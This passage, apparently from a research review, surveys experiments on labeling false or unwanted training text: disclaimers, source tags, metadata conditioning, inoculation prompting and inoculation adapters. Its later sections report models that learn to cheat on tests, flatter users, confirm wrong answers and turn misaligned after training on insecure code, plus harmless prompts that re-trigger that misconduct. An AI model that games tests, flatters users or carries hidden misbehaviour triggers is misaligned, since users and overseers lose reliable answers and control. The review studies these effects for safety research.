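The number of training documents could also explain that pattern. Without warnings, belief in the subtle facts and the events before the cutoff was already high after 10,000 documents, while belief in egregious facts kept growing beyond that. If a warning halved the effect of each document, 40,000 marked documents would work like 20,000 unmarked ones, still more than enough for a plausible fact but not for an egregious one. The warnings could therefore have weakened every document equally but had a visible effect only on belief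 in the egregious facts. Repeating the experiment with 2,000 or 5,000 documents would test this and be closer to real training data, where few misconceptions get 20 million tokens of unanimous support.

The scoring could also hide an effect. The judge labeled each answer to an open question as fitting the false account, fitting the true one or unclear, and the researchers discarded the unclear answers. If 60 of 100 answers were false, 20 true and 20 unclear, the belief rate would be 60 / 80 = 75 percent. If a warning made the model more hesitant, so that 30 answers were false, 10 true and 60 unclear, the rate would still be 75 percent, even though the model asserted the falsehood half as often.

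The experiment is good evidence that a disclaimer doesn't reliably protect a model from a large body of consistent false text, but much weaker evidence about a mixed collection in which some pages repeat a misconception and others refute it. It also did not test whether training on labeled documents helps a model recognize other falsehoods, which is the main benefit supporters of labeling expect.

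### Fiction and debunking

Novels are full of false statements, and few contain reminders that the events didn't happen, but models still learn that Hogwarts is not a real school. Sutradhar and Roger tested this ability by asking models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional things was real. Their model trained with tags kept most of its original ability to tell them apart, but models that had each trained on 10,000 untagged generated documents about one false fact lost much of it. Training on such documents can therefore make a model worse at telling real things from fictional ones, even on subjects far from the false fact.

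Models probably correctly treat Hogwarts as fictional because reviews, encyclopedia entries and interviews describe it that way. Like the unmarked pages in the toy example, those pages discuss the subject from outside the story, which a disclaimer attached only to the story doesn't do. The Makebelievistan line was the closest that Slocum and colleagues came to a fiction label, and it failed on plausible facts.

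Removing fiction altogether would also have drawbacks. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compared two versions of BERT, each trained on two billion words, one from Wikipedia alone and the other from Wikipedia and novels. The Wikipedia-only model was better overall at predicting missing words in new Wikipedia articles, but the model trained on both did better on words such as "you" and "could", and on language about people. The fiction was not labeled, and the comparison did not test whether either model treated invented events as real.

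Debunking articles differ from documents with a disclaimer in what follows the claim. If a page states the claim c and then gives a verdict v, the loss is

L = −log p(c) − log p(v | c).

The second term trains the model to produce the verdict after reading the claim, which gives it direct practice in discernment that a disclaimer at the top does not. But the first term now raises the probability of the claim with no warning before it, so a debunking page can also teach the model the misconception it corrects. This risk is smaller because writers usually introduce the claim with words such as "many people think", which give the model a cue to learn from, and because most of a good debunking article is made up of true statements about the subject.

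Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment is encouraging because models trained on corrected posts rarely asserted the arson story. But correcting only the figure did not help, so the correction has to cover the whole story. Masking the claim, as in training on target answers, would remove the first term of the loss.

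## Source tags that mark text as reliable or unreliable

A *source tag* is a string attached to training text to indicate where the text came from or how reliable it is. Unlike a written warning, which relies on a meaning the model already knows, a tag can start with no meaning. The model can learn how much to rely on a tag from whether the tagged text agrees with the rest of the data. It could not learn this from the implanted documents in *Believe It or Not*, which may be why the credibility of their sources had so little effect.

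### How a random string can acquire a meaning

Suppose the training data refers to Cleopatra only by a made-up alias, xyz. One training item is "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag and the rest defines xyz as Cleopatra. Others are questions about xyz, such as "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen". A model that has learned the definition can use what it knows about Cleopatra to predict the answers.

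A second tag, "asdfgh", comes before definitions that conflict with the answers. One of them defines abc as Socrates, but the questions about abc have answers that don't fit Socrates. With some made-up probabilities, the loss on a training answer might be:

| Tag | Probability of the answer if the model ignores the definition | If it uses the definition | Loss on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwerty (definitions agree) | 20% | 90% | 1.61 → 0.11 |
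| asdfgh (definitions conflict) | 20% | 5% | 1.61 → 3.00 |

Using the first tag's definitions lowers the loss and using the second tag's raises it, so training favors parameters that treat the two tags differently. This pressure comes only from the questions, but the model still has to predict every word of every definition, regardless of its tag.

It is less obvious that the tags would affect what the model learns from new definitions that come without questions. Developers care about this case because most claims on the web don't come with a way to check them.

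### An experiment in two stages

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this on the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model. They used six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. The tags and aliases were random strings.

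| People | Stage | Definition | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | First | Reliable tag, agrees with the answers | Yes |
| 1,000 | First | Unreliable tag, conflicts with the answers | Yes |
| 400 | First | None | Yes |
| 400 | First | None, and the questions use real names | Yes |
| 320 | Second | Reliable tag | No |
| 320 | Second | Unreliable tag | No |
| 320 | Second | A new tag | No |
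| 240 | Neither | None | No |

In the first stage, the model trained on the definitions and on five of the six questions about each person, and the researchers kept the sixth for testing. In the second stage, it trained only on new definitions, all of them correct. If the model learned from a definition that an alias meant Marie Curie, it could then answer questions about that alias. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with different strings and different divisions of the people.

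After the first stage, the model did better on people whose definitions agreed with the answers than on people with no definitions. After the second stage, it answered more questions correctly about new people defined with the reliable tag than about those defined with the unreliable one. The difference was small but statistically clear. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning* because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text, though no one had designed it to.

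The training loss was almost identical for definitions with the two tags, so the model had learned to write both kinds about equally well. But it used one kind more when answering questions. A disclaimer is similarly meant to let a model learn to write a claim without treating it as true.

The effect also appeared with questions about films and books, in Llama-2-7B, and in an image-recognition network trained on grids of digits. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, since a small model may have learned too little about Socrates to detect whether a definition fits the answers.

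### Where the tags worked less well

The model still absorbed some of the conflicting definitions. It did slightly worse on those people than on people with no definitions, even though using the definitions raised its training loss. The researchers suggest that seeing an alias next to a name is enough to create some association between the two.

A second test asked directly for the name behind an alias. The gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was wider, but definitions with the new tag did better than those with the reliable one. The researchers could not explain the new tag's advantage, and the reliable tag did better when they trained on both stages' data together. The two-stage result is good evidence that a model absorbs less from a source with a bad record, but not that it absorbs more from a source with a good record than from an unknown one.

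The position of the tag also mattered. On the naming test, the effect appeared only when the definition ended with the person's name. When the tag came last, the effect was absent on that test and weaker on ordinary questions. In that order, the model predicts the name before it processes the tag, just as it predicts the false claim on a debunking page before it reaches the verdict.

In another variation, the researchers skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements as measured by the naming test, but not as measured by questions about attributes such as the country where a person lived. So even a plain negation did not reliably stop the model from using the negated statement.

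Most real sources are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the researchers also varied how often the definitions under each tag were correct. When half the definitions under each tag were correct, the model treated the tags alike. When definitions were correct for 95 percent of the people under the reliable tag and wrong for 95 percent under the unreliable tag, the model relied on the tag more than on the evidence in the questions. It learned wrong definitions tagged reliable better than correct definitions tagged unreliable. Tagging a good encyclopedia as reliable could likewise make its occasional errors harder to correct.

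### Two explanations

The first explanation concerns gradients, the directions in which training pushes the parameters. Let g_d be the gradient of the loss on a definition and g_q the gradient of the loss on a related question and its answer. A training step of size η on the definition moves the parameters by −η g_d. If the step is small, the loss on the question changes by about

−η (g_d · g_q).

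If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and learning the definition also makes the right answer more probable. If they are at right angles, the model learns the definition but its answer doesn't change.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these gradients after the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions. Definitions with the reliable tag had larger gradients than those with the unreliable tag, and their gradients were better aligned with those of the related questions. The first stage had therefore made a training step on a reliable-tag definition more useful for answering questions.

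Why the gradients align is less clear. One possible cause is training on small batches of examples, which tends to favor parameters at which the gradients of different examples agree. The tag effect weakened as the batches grew and almost disappeared when each batch contained all the data. But models trained on larger batches also did worse on everything else, so the comparison doesn't show whether small batches cause the alignment.

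The second explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions differently depending on their tag, then learn to use only the store that helps it answer questions. New definitions with the reliable tag would go into the useful store.

If the model checked the tag when answering, a probe should detect the tag in the model's activations on a question. With the standard word order, the probe could not identify which tag a definition had, or even whether the alias had a definition. The probe succeeded only when the alias came before the tag. This counts against the simple version of the explanation, though the model might retrieve only reliable definitions and get noise when it finds none. The two explanations are also compatible, since one concerns how training creates the difference and the other how the model stores it.

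### Agreement with the data is not truth

A model learns to treat a source tag as reliable when the tagged text agrees with the rest of the training data, whether or not that data is true. In Dolma, for example, Jia and colleagues found more support than opposition for the claim that fluoridated water raises cancer risk. An accurate health site would disagree with most of the data on that question. The model might still learn that the site is reliable from its text on other subjects, but it would be less likely to do so for a site devoted to debunking popular misconceptions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could gain support from text that seems consistent.

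A developer could avoid this by basing the tags on fact-checks and adding enough verified text for the model to learn what the tags mean. But a single rating for each source would still be crude. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), work on the Learn2Discern benchmark identified this as a core limitation of overall source ratings, because a source's credibility depends on the claim.

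### Labels in pretraining

Researchers have also labeled pretraining text, though usually for purposes other than truth. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared filtering out unwanted text with keeping and labeling it. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. For one task, they used a classifier to score every sentence for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one, a method called *conditional training*. They then gave the model the good marker before it wrote text.

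Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. It also beat filtering on toxicity and on leaking personal information, but filtering did better on following a style guide for code. Labeling text from the start of pretraining reduced toxicity much more than introducing the same markers only in fine-tuning.

The method Korbak and colleagues tested is the best precedent for keeping bad text and labeling it. Unlike adding disclaimers, it also marks the good text, and the good marker is present when the model writes. With accurate labels, the model never trains on a bad sentence directly after the good marker. But Korbak and colleagues mention falsehoods only as a motive and did not test them. Falsehoods are also harder than insults to label from wording alone.

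Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a marker helps a model learn useful facts from a mixture that is mostly junk. One eighth of the text consisted of generated biographies that the model saw 100 times each. The rest came from a pool of 100 million other biographies, most of which the model never saw. The junk reduced how much useful knowledge the model stored per parameter by up to a factor of 20. When they put a special token before the useful biographies, the reduction was only a factor of two. When the model saw the useful biographies 300 times each, with the token, it matched a model that saw them 100 times each without junk.

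Allen-Zhu and Li didn't need to tell the model beforehand which marker indicated useful text. Marking the junk also worked, but they consider it less practical because junk comes from many sites. They suggest putting a domain name such as wikipedia.org before every document.

However, none of the junk was false. It was hard to learn because it rarely repeated, and highly repetitive junk did no damage. Popular misconceptions repeat constantly, so a model given the same kind of marker could learn that a site full of them is worth remembering.

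### Web addresses as tags

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested domain names as source tags on real web text. For the first 90 percent of pretraining, they put each document's domain name in front of it and left the name out of the loss. For the last 10 percent, they used documents without domain names, so that the model would also work when a user didn't supply one. A model trained only on text with domain names averaged 50.3 percent across ten tests, compared with 56.7 percent for the two-phase method and 55.7 percent for ordinary training.

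A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Replacing each domain name with a random string worked equally well, so the labels only had to show which documents belonged together, as with the random tags in the alias experiment.

The amount of detail also matters. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained with web addresses or detailed quality scores before documents matched, after 60 billion tokens, a baseline trained on 100 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. A simple reliable-or-unreliable tag is coarse, so it may not make training as efficient. Developers now use such labels in large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes pretraining a model with the content type, language, domain and source written before each text, also to make training more efficient.

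| Experiment | What the labels indicated | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Agreement with question-answer pairs | Absorption of new definitions |
| Korbak and colleagues | Toxicity, personal information or code style | The same three qualities, and general ability |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Useful or junk biographies | Knowledge stored per parameter |
| Gao and colleagues | Web domain | Average score on ten tests, including TruthfulQA, and toxicity |
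| *Beyond URLs* | Web address, quality or topic | Training efficiency |

Only Gao and colleagues measured truthfulness, using TruthfulQA as one of ten tests. The scores on it, in percent, were mixed. DCLM, RefinedWeb and C4 are collections of web text, listed from highest to lowest quality, judged by the models' average scores.

| Model and training text | Ordinary training | With domain names |
|---|---|---|
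| 600 million parameters, DCLM | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion, DCLM | 35.2 | 35.0 |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 |

Only the gain on C4 is clearly larger than sampling error. Domain names may help most when the text is poor, but each figure comes from a single training run. On DCLM, the ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model reached 37.8 percent when it trained on more text, so most of the 3.3-point gain there doesn't require tags.

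The researchers also put a made-up fact-checking site's name before the TruthfulQA questions. This raised the score of the model trained with domain names from 38.5 to 40.1 percent. But it raised the ordinary model's score slightly more, from 35.2 to 37.1 percent, so there is no sign that training with domain names made the prompt more effective. The same approach worked better against toxic output, which fell in both models when the text started with Wikipedia's domain name, and fell more in the one trained with domain names.

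None of these pretraining experiments tagged false statements as false. A direct test would pretrain one model on true and false text with reliability tags, another on the same text without tags and a third on only the true text, then ask each model ordinary questions. If the final, untagged phase of training included falsehoods, the first model would finish its training by learning to write them without a tag.

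### Recognizing a good source and relying on it

Models can also weigh sources that appear in a prompt. This should be easier than learning from tagged training text, because the model has both the claim and its source in context when it answers.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters, written in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopedia Britannica to fan fiction. They prompted the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table shows error rates when the unreliable source was fan fiction and the reliable source, if any, was Britannica.

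| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer from the unreliable source alone | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Choose the reliable source when the two conflict | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Keep the unreliable source out of a summary | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

The models could identify the better sources when asked, but often did not act on this when answering. In one case, Gemini wrote while planning a summary that fan fiction is not a factual source, then included a grant program mentioned only in the fan fiction. Models that reason before answering did much better at choosing between conflicting sources. When given a single unreliable source, however, o4-mini and o3 nearly always repeated its claims, while Gemini did so in 37 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the source. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest pretraining with source information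 as a possible remedy, but did not test it.

These models are now old, and newer ones vary widely. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models fictional scenarios in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four. The researchers then swapped the two records and measured how much the models' choices changed.

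| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

If only two answers are possible, both are equally likely beforehand and the sources err independently, the better source's answer is seven times as likely to be right as the other's: (7/8 × 4/8) / (1/8 × 4/8) = 7. It is therefore sensible for a model to always follow the source with the better record, as GPT-6 Sol did. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source almost every time but ignored its record when choosing an answer. GPT-5.4 gave little weight to the records but a lot to whether reports came from independent observations, so a small change doesn't always mean that a model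 ignores evidence.

Instructions can narrow the gap. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts before the question raised the effect of the swap from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organizing those facts by source and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64.4 points. The same changes had almost no effect on how the smaller Qwen3.5-9B used the records. So some models already have the information they need but make little use of it unless prompted, and training might teach them to use it.

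Repetition can also override a source's credibility. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting tables about fictional people, places and products. Most models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media users. But when a social media user's table appeared twice, every model favored it over the government's. The models kept their preference for the government when a single table listed two users as its sources, so repeating the text had more influence than adding a second source.

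Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer when a table was repeated as it had given without the repetition. Together, the fine-tuning and a prompt to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points in conflicts between governments and social media users. The training carried over to these kinds of sources even though its examples included only newspapers and individuals.

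## Instructions that ask for falsehoods during training

The most effective warning that Slocum and colleagues tried in *Believe It or Not* was an instruction to act as if the false account were true. *Inoculation prompting* applies a similar idea to bad answers of any kind. Developers fine-tune the model to give bad answers, with an instruction to do so in every training example, and then use the model without that instruction.

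Suppose a dataset has thousands of questions about joints, each with a wrong answer, and a developer wants to keep it because the answers are clearly written. Fine-tuning on it directly would teach the model to answer wrongly. If the words "Give a wrong answer" came before each question, a model that follows instructions would answer wrongly even before training. The instruction marks the answer as false, as a disclaimer would, but it also gives a truthful model a reason to write it.

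Two groups developed the method at the same time and published it in October 2025, in separate papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) mostly studied OpenAI's GPT-4.1, while Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied smaller open models.

### Leaving less to learn

Both groups propose that the instruction works by leaving training with little to change. Under the next-token loss, the upward push on the target token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives "arthritis" a probability of 5 percent, the push is 0.95. If an instruction to answer wrongly raises that probability to 90 percent, the push falls to 0.10.

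Wichers and colleagues turn this into a rough formula for how much training changes the model's behavior when the instruction is absent:

change = k × (T_data − T_instruction)

- T_data is how often the training answers show the unwanted behavior.
- T_instruction is how often the model shows it under the instruction before training.
- k is the share of the learned change that carries over to prompts without the instruction.

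Suppose a model agrees with 20 percent of users' wrong answers, and every training answer shows agreement. With k = 0.9 for the two instructions, the formula predicts:

| Training prompt | Agreement under that prompt before training | Agreement after training, without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 20% | 20 + 80 = 100% |
| Weak instruction | 40% | 20 + 0.9 × 60 = 74% |
| Strong instruction | 90% | 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 29% |

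So a developer should choose the instruction that produces the most bad behavior from the model before training. Wichers and colleagues checked this in five cases. In four of them, the instructions that produced more of the behavior also protected better against it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90.

The fifth case fits the explanation less well. The researchers trained a base model, Qwen-2-7B, on programs that cheat by passing only the tests they are given. None of the instructions made the model cheat before training, yet training with them reduced cheating afterwards. According to the formula, that requires a low k, meaning the model learned to cheat but mostly confined the cheating to prompts with the instruction. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, reduced cheating much less, so changing the prompt between training and testing was not enough on its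 own.

Inoculation prompting could therefore work by preventing the model from learning a behavior or by tying the behavior to the prompt. A developer would much prefer the first, because a behavior tied to a prompt can return.

### Learning one trait without the other

Tan and colleagues first tested a harmless example, fine-tuning models on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an inoculation prompt, the models learned both habits. When every training example included an instruction to speak Spanish, Qwen2.5-7B later gave 75 percent of its answers in capitalized English under a neutral prompt asking it to be concise. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, it gave 96 percent of its answers in Spanish with normal capitalization.

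The instruction's effect seems to depend on what the model has already learned to do in response to it. In another experiment, researchers first taught Qwen to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob". They then trained it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice", and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same training made the model speak German as Bob too. A similar test with capital letters gave weaker results.

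They also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which normally leads to emergent misalignment, the spread of misconduct to unrelated subjects. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated this spread. A prompt that described subtly faulty code also worked, but a similar prompt that didn't mention the faults did not. Prompts containing "malicious" reduced the spread more than those containing only "evil".

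However, the trained model still wrote insecure code without the prompt. Tan and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted to stop only the wider misconduct. For labeled falsehoods, it would be at best a partial success, because a model trained this way on wrong advice about cars might stop suggesting bank robberies but still give the wrong advice about cars.

### Agreeing with users' mistakes

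Wichers and colleagues' experiment on agreement with users is more closely related to truthfulness. They trained Gemma 2B on 1,000 examples in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether it is right. The user was always right, and the target reply praised the user, confirmed the answer and worked through the problem. Nothing in the data was false, but the model learned to confirm wrong answers too.

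Most of the instructions to treat the user as correct during training reduced the model's habit of doing so at test time, both on the same kind of problem and on other tasks. Most also slightly reduced its accuracy at finding divisors. For comparison, the researchers trained a model without an instruction and warned it at test time that the user might be wrong. The best of seven warnings reduced the habit only slightly.

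The method depended heavily on wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Training with instructions to praise the user made the model praise users less, but most of these instructions left its agreement with wrong answers unchanged or increased it. The instruction has to describe the actual fault in the data, so a developer who doesn't know what the fault is can't write a good one.

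An instruction can also keep a model from learning something useful. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful, empathetic answers under an instruction to be playful, it learned neither trait well, because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. Similarly, an instruction to give wrong medical answers might stop a model from learning the correct facts those answers contain. In two other experiments, the instruction's protection seemed to weaken as training went on. Wichers and colleagues suspect that the training gradually overrode the model's interpretation of the instruction.

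### Training on obvious lies

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, applied inoculation prompting to false statements. They collected 6,000 trivia questions with confident, clearly wrong answers. In the training prompt, they told the model that it answers trivia questions incorrectly and handles everything else truthfully and helpfully.

They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers it had written under that prompt, and another on wrong answers by Qwen3-32B. They then asked both copies questions unrelated to trivia. When the training prompt was present, 11.6 percent of answers were misaligned in the copy trained on its own wrong answers and 21.6 percent in the copy trained on Qwen's, even though the prompt called for truthful answers to everything except trivia.

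A model's own answers are already probable under the prompt, so training on them should change the model less. That fits the lower figure and the results under two reworded prompts, one describing a model that gives obvious answers to trivia questions and the other a model that gives right answers. The copy trained on its own lies showed no misconduct under either prompt. In a repeat with two other models, using the model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

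These tests measured misconduct rather than wrong trivia answers, so they don't show whether the models would answer trivia questions truthfully without the prompt. A study of labeled falsehoods would need to repeat the original questions and include new ones on the same subjects.

### Harmless prompts that bring the behavior back

Misconduct is more worrying when it follows a harmless prompt than when it follows an instruction to be evil, which should produce some bad answers from any obedient model. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" brought back misconduct in the model they had trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues got the same effect by telling such a model that it was a "maximally truth-seeking AI". That prompt did not cause misconduct in the original GPT-4.1 or in a copy trained on secure code, so the training on insecure code was responsible. Adding an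 instruction to be truthful could therefore make such a model behave worse.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tried to predict which prompts bring the trained behavior back. They trained Qwen2.5 models on bad medical, financial, legal, security and sports advice, using the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. At test time, the 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time with no prompt and 48.1 percent of the time with the training prompt.

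The researchers then tried many other prompts and compared the model's internal activity just before each answer with its activity during training. The more similar the activity, the more misconduct a prompt tended to cause, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Similarity in the prompts' meaning predicted misconduct less well, with a correlation of 0.67. The comparison somewhat favors internal activity, because the researchers used the layer of the network where the correlation was highest. Still, the result suggests that developers can't find every risky prompt by looking for wording that resembles the training instruction.

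One proposed remedy is to replace the English instruction with an invented token that users can't type. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained such a token to produce the unwanted behavior, then removed the token before deployment. This worked for cheating on tasks but failed for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users. Their analysis suggests that the method prevents users from triggering the behavior but doesn't remove it from the model. Even with a secret token, ordinary words can still elicit misconduct. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a test prompt that hinted at a simulation raised the rate of misconduct from 0.21 to 0.43.

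*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) instead changes the prompts on the good training examples. Each gets a neutral prompt, an unrelated statement or a negated version of the inoculation prompt. The model then sees good answers after prompts that resemble the instruction but don't ask for bad behavior, so it has to learn what the instruction means and not just react to its wording. The unmarked pages in the earlier toy disclaimer example had a similar role.

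### When an instruction can't produce the behavior

If inoculation prompting works by leaving less to learn, it should protect poorly when the model can't or won't follow the instruction. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested three such cases:

- A model learned to write French in a cipher it had never seen.
- A model with safety training learned to write hate speech, which it had refused to produce when instructed.
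- A base model, which doesn't reliably follow instructions, learned sycophancy.

Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these tests. In their alternative, the researchers replace the instruction with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. They first train the adapter on examples of the bad behavior alone and freeze it. They keep it attached while they train a second adapter on the real data, which contains both good and bad behavior. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second.

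The first adapter supplies the bad behavior during training, so the second learns less of it. A random adapter of the same size gave no protection, and one trained on an unrelated trait gave only a little. Adapters that supplied the bad behavior worked well in all three cases, and in the third they were the only method that reduced sycophancy.

The adapters also created fewer hidden triggers. In three further experiments, models trained with inoculation prompts misbehaved after negated instructions, sentences with a similar structure or harmless uses of words such as "evil". The basic version of the adapter added no such triggers, but it suppressed more of the useful behavior than inoculation prompting did. The margins of error across all nine experiments were too wide to tell how much better the adapters are overall.

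These failures can matter for falsehoods too, even though it is easy to get a chat model to answer wrongly, because "Give a wrong answer" doesn't specify which wrong answer to give. If ten wrong answers are equally likely under the instruction, each has a probability of at most 10 percent, and training still has to teach the model the one in the data. A general instruction may therefore work better for a popular misconception, which a model can guess, than for an invented name or date.

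### Thousands of false facts in a tag

A prompt can instead state the particular falsehood. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger put false facts in tags before their training documents and excluded the tags from the loss. They wanted a single model that would believe any fact placed in the tag, so that safety researchers could test how it behaves under different false beliefs without training a new model for each one.

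They generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 fields, from astronomy to video games, and trained copies of Qwen3-8B on different numbers of them. They then put new false facts in the tag and asked the models simple questions about them. They counted an answer as belief only if it relied on the false fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt.

| False facts in training | Belief in new tagged facts |
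|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 86% |

The model had therefore learned a general rule about the tag, not just a list of facts. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the test easier. After training on 4,000 facts, belief reached only about 60 percent on false claims from two public datasets, compared with 76 percent on the researchers' own claims. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, used the tagged facts about 90 percent of the time but usually mentioned where they came from. By the stricter measure, its belief never exceeded 20 percent.

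The tag presents its contents as fact, and Sutradhar and Roger included some documents about true facts so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. Because the tag is more like the premise of a novel than a disclaimer, the results are only weak evidence about labels that contradict the text below them.

The untagged training data also mattered. When the researchers trained only on tagged documents, the false facts leaked into untagged answers at a rate of 0.56, even at the lowest learning rate. They therefore added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag, paired with the original model's answers. This supports the earlier point that a label works better when the training data also includes unlabeled text.

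### Effects on the sense of what is real

The tagged model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, although training on so many falsehoods could make a model credulous in general. These figures from Sutradhar and Roger cover 24 real things and 24 invented ones, such as a mineral called orrenite. The separation is the average probability the model assigns to "real" for the real things minus the average for the invented ones.

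| Model | "Real" for real things | "Real" for invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on many facts, with tags | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |
| Trained on one false fact, without tags | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

The last row averages 25 models, each trained on a different false fact. All the models still recognized real things, but those trained without tags had become much more likely to accept invented ones. The tagged model was trained on over a thousand facts and accepted invented things far less often.

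The difference between the tagged and untagged models can't be attributed to the tag alone. The tagged model also trained on true facts and ordinary requests, and on at most about 500 documents per fact, compared with 10,000 for each untagged model. A fair comparison would train two models on the same material, with the tags removed for one of them.

The researchers also looked for signs that the model internally treated the tagged facts as false. They used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activity in a network's middle layers into the words that activity makes more likely. At each position, they counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken" in English or Chinese. Just after a false fact in the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words, compared with 0.007 after a true one. In the trained model, the signal almost disappeared, averaging 0.013 for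 false facts and 0.010 for true ones.

The internal signal had also weakened outside the tag. When the researchers put false statements in the prompt without a tag, the count was 1.74 in the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. This counts against the hope, held by people who favor labeling, that it will sharpen a model's ability to detect falsehoods. But the weakening may be a result of teaching the model to accept what the tag states, and a label meaning "false" might have a different effect.

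A low count also doesn't prove belief. The trained model defended false facts through two rounds of objections in 47 percent of conversations, compared with 0.6 percent for the original model. But its count for a given fact was unrelated to whether it defended that fact.

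## What internal representations show about truth and falsehood

Training on labeled falsehoods could sharpen a model's internal distinction between true and false statements even if its answers stay the same. Researchers look for that distinction by training probes on the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes while processing a text.

### How a probe works

A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a vector. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at each layer:

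1. They collected simple statements, half of them true and half false, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. They ran each statement through the model and recorded the vector at the final period, where the model has already processed the whole sentence.
3. They subtracted the average vector, leaving a vector h for each statement.
4. On 70 percent of the statements, they adjusted a vector w until the formula below gave values near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones.
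5. They tested w on the other 30 percent.

p(true) = σ(w · h)

As in the DPO loss, σ turns any number into a probability. Researchers call w a *truth direction* because the probe rates a statement as more likely to be true the further its vector lies in that direction. The language model doesn't change during this process.

The usual score, the AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

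A high score on held-out statements of the same kind is weak evidence that a probe detects truth in general. Poulis and colleagues used 1,116 training statements about cities, each represented by 4,096 numbers, so some direction was almost certain to separate the true statements from the false ones. The 478 test statements had the same form and subject, so a probe could score well by detecting anything that distinguishes true city statements from false ones. Researchers therefore also test probes on other subjects and sentence forms.

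### Truth, association and likelihood

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that classifiers trained on a language model's activations could predict whether a statement was true. Collin Burns and colleagues found similar directions without truth labels, by searching for ones along which statements with opposite truth values lie far apart. But Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on statements containing "not".

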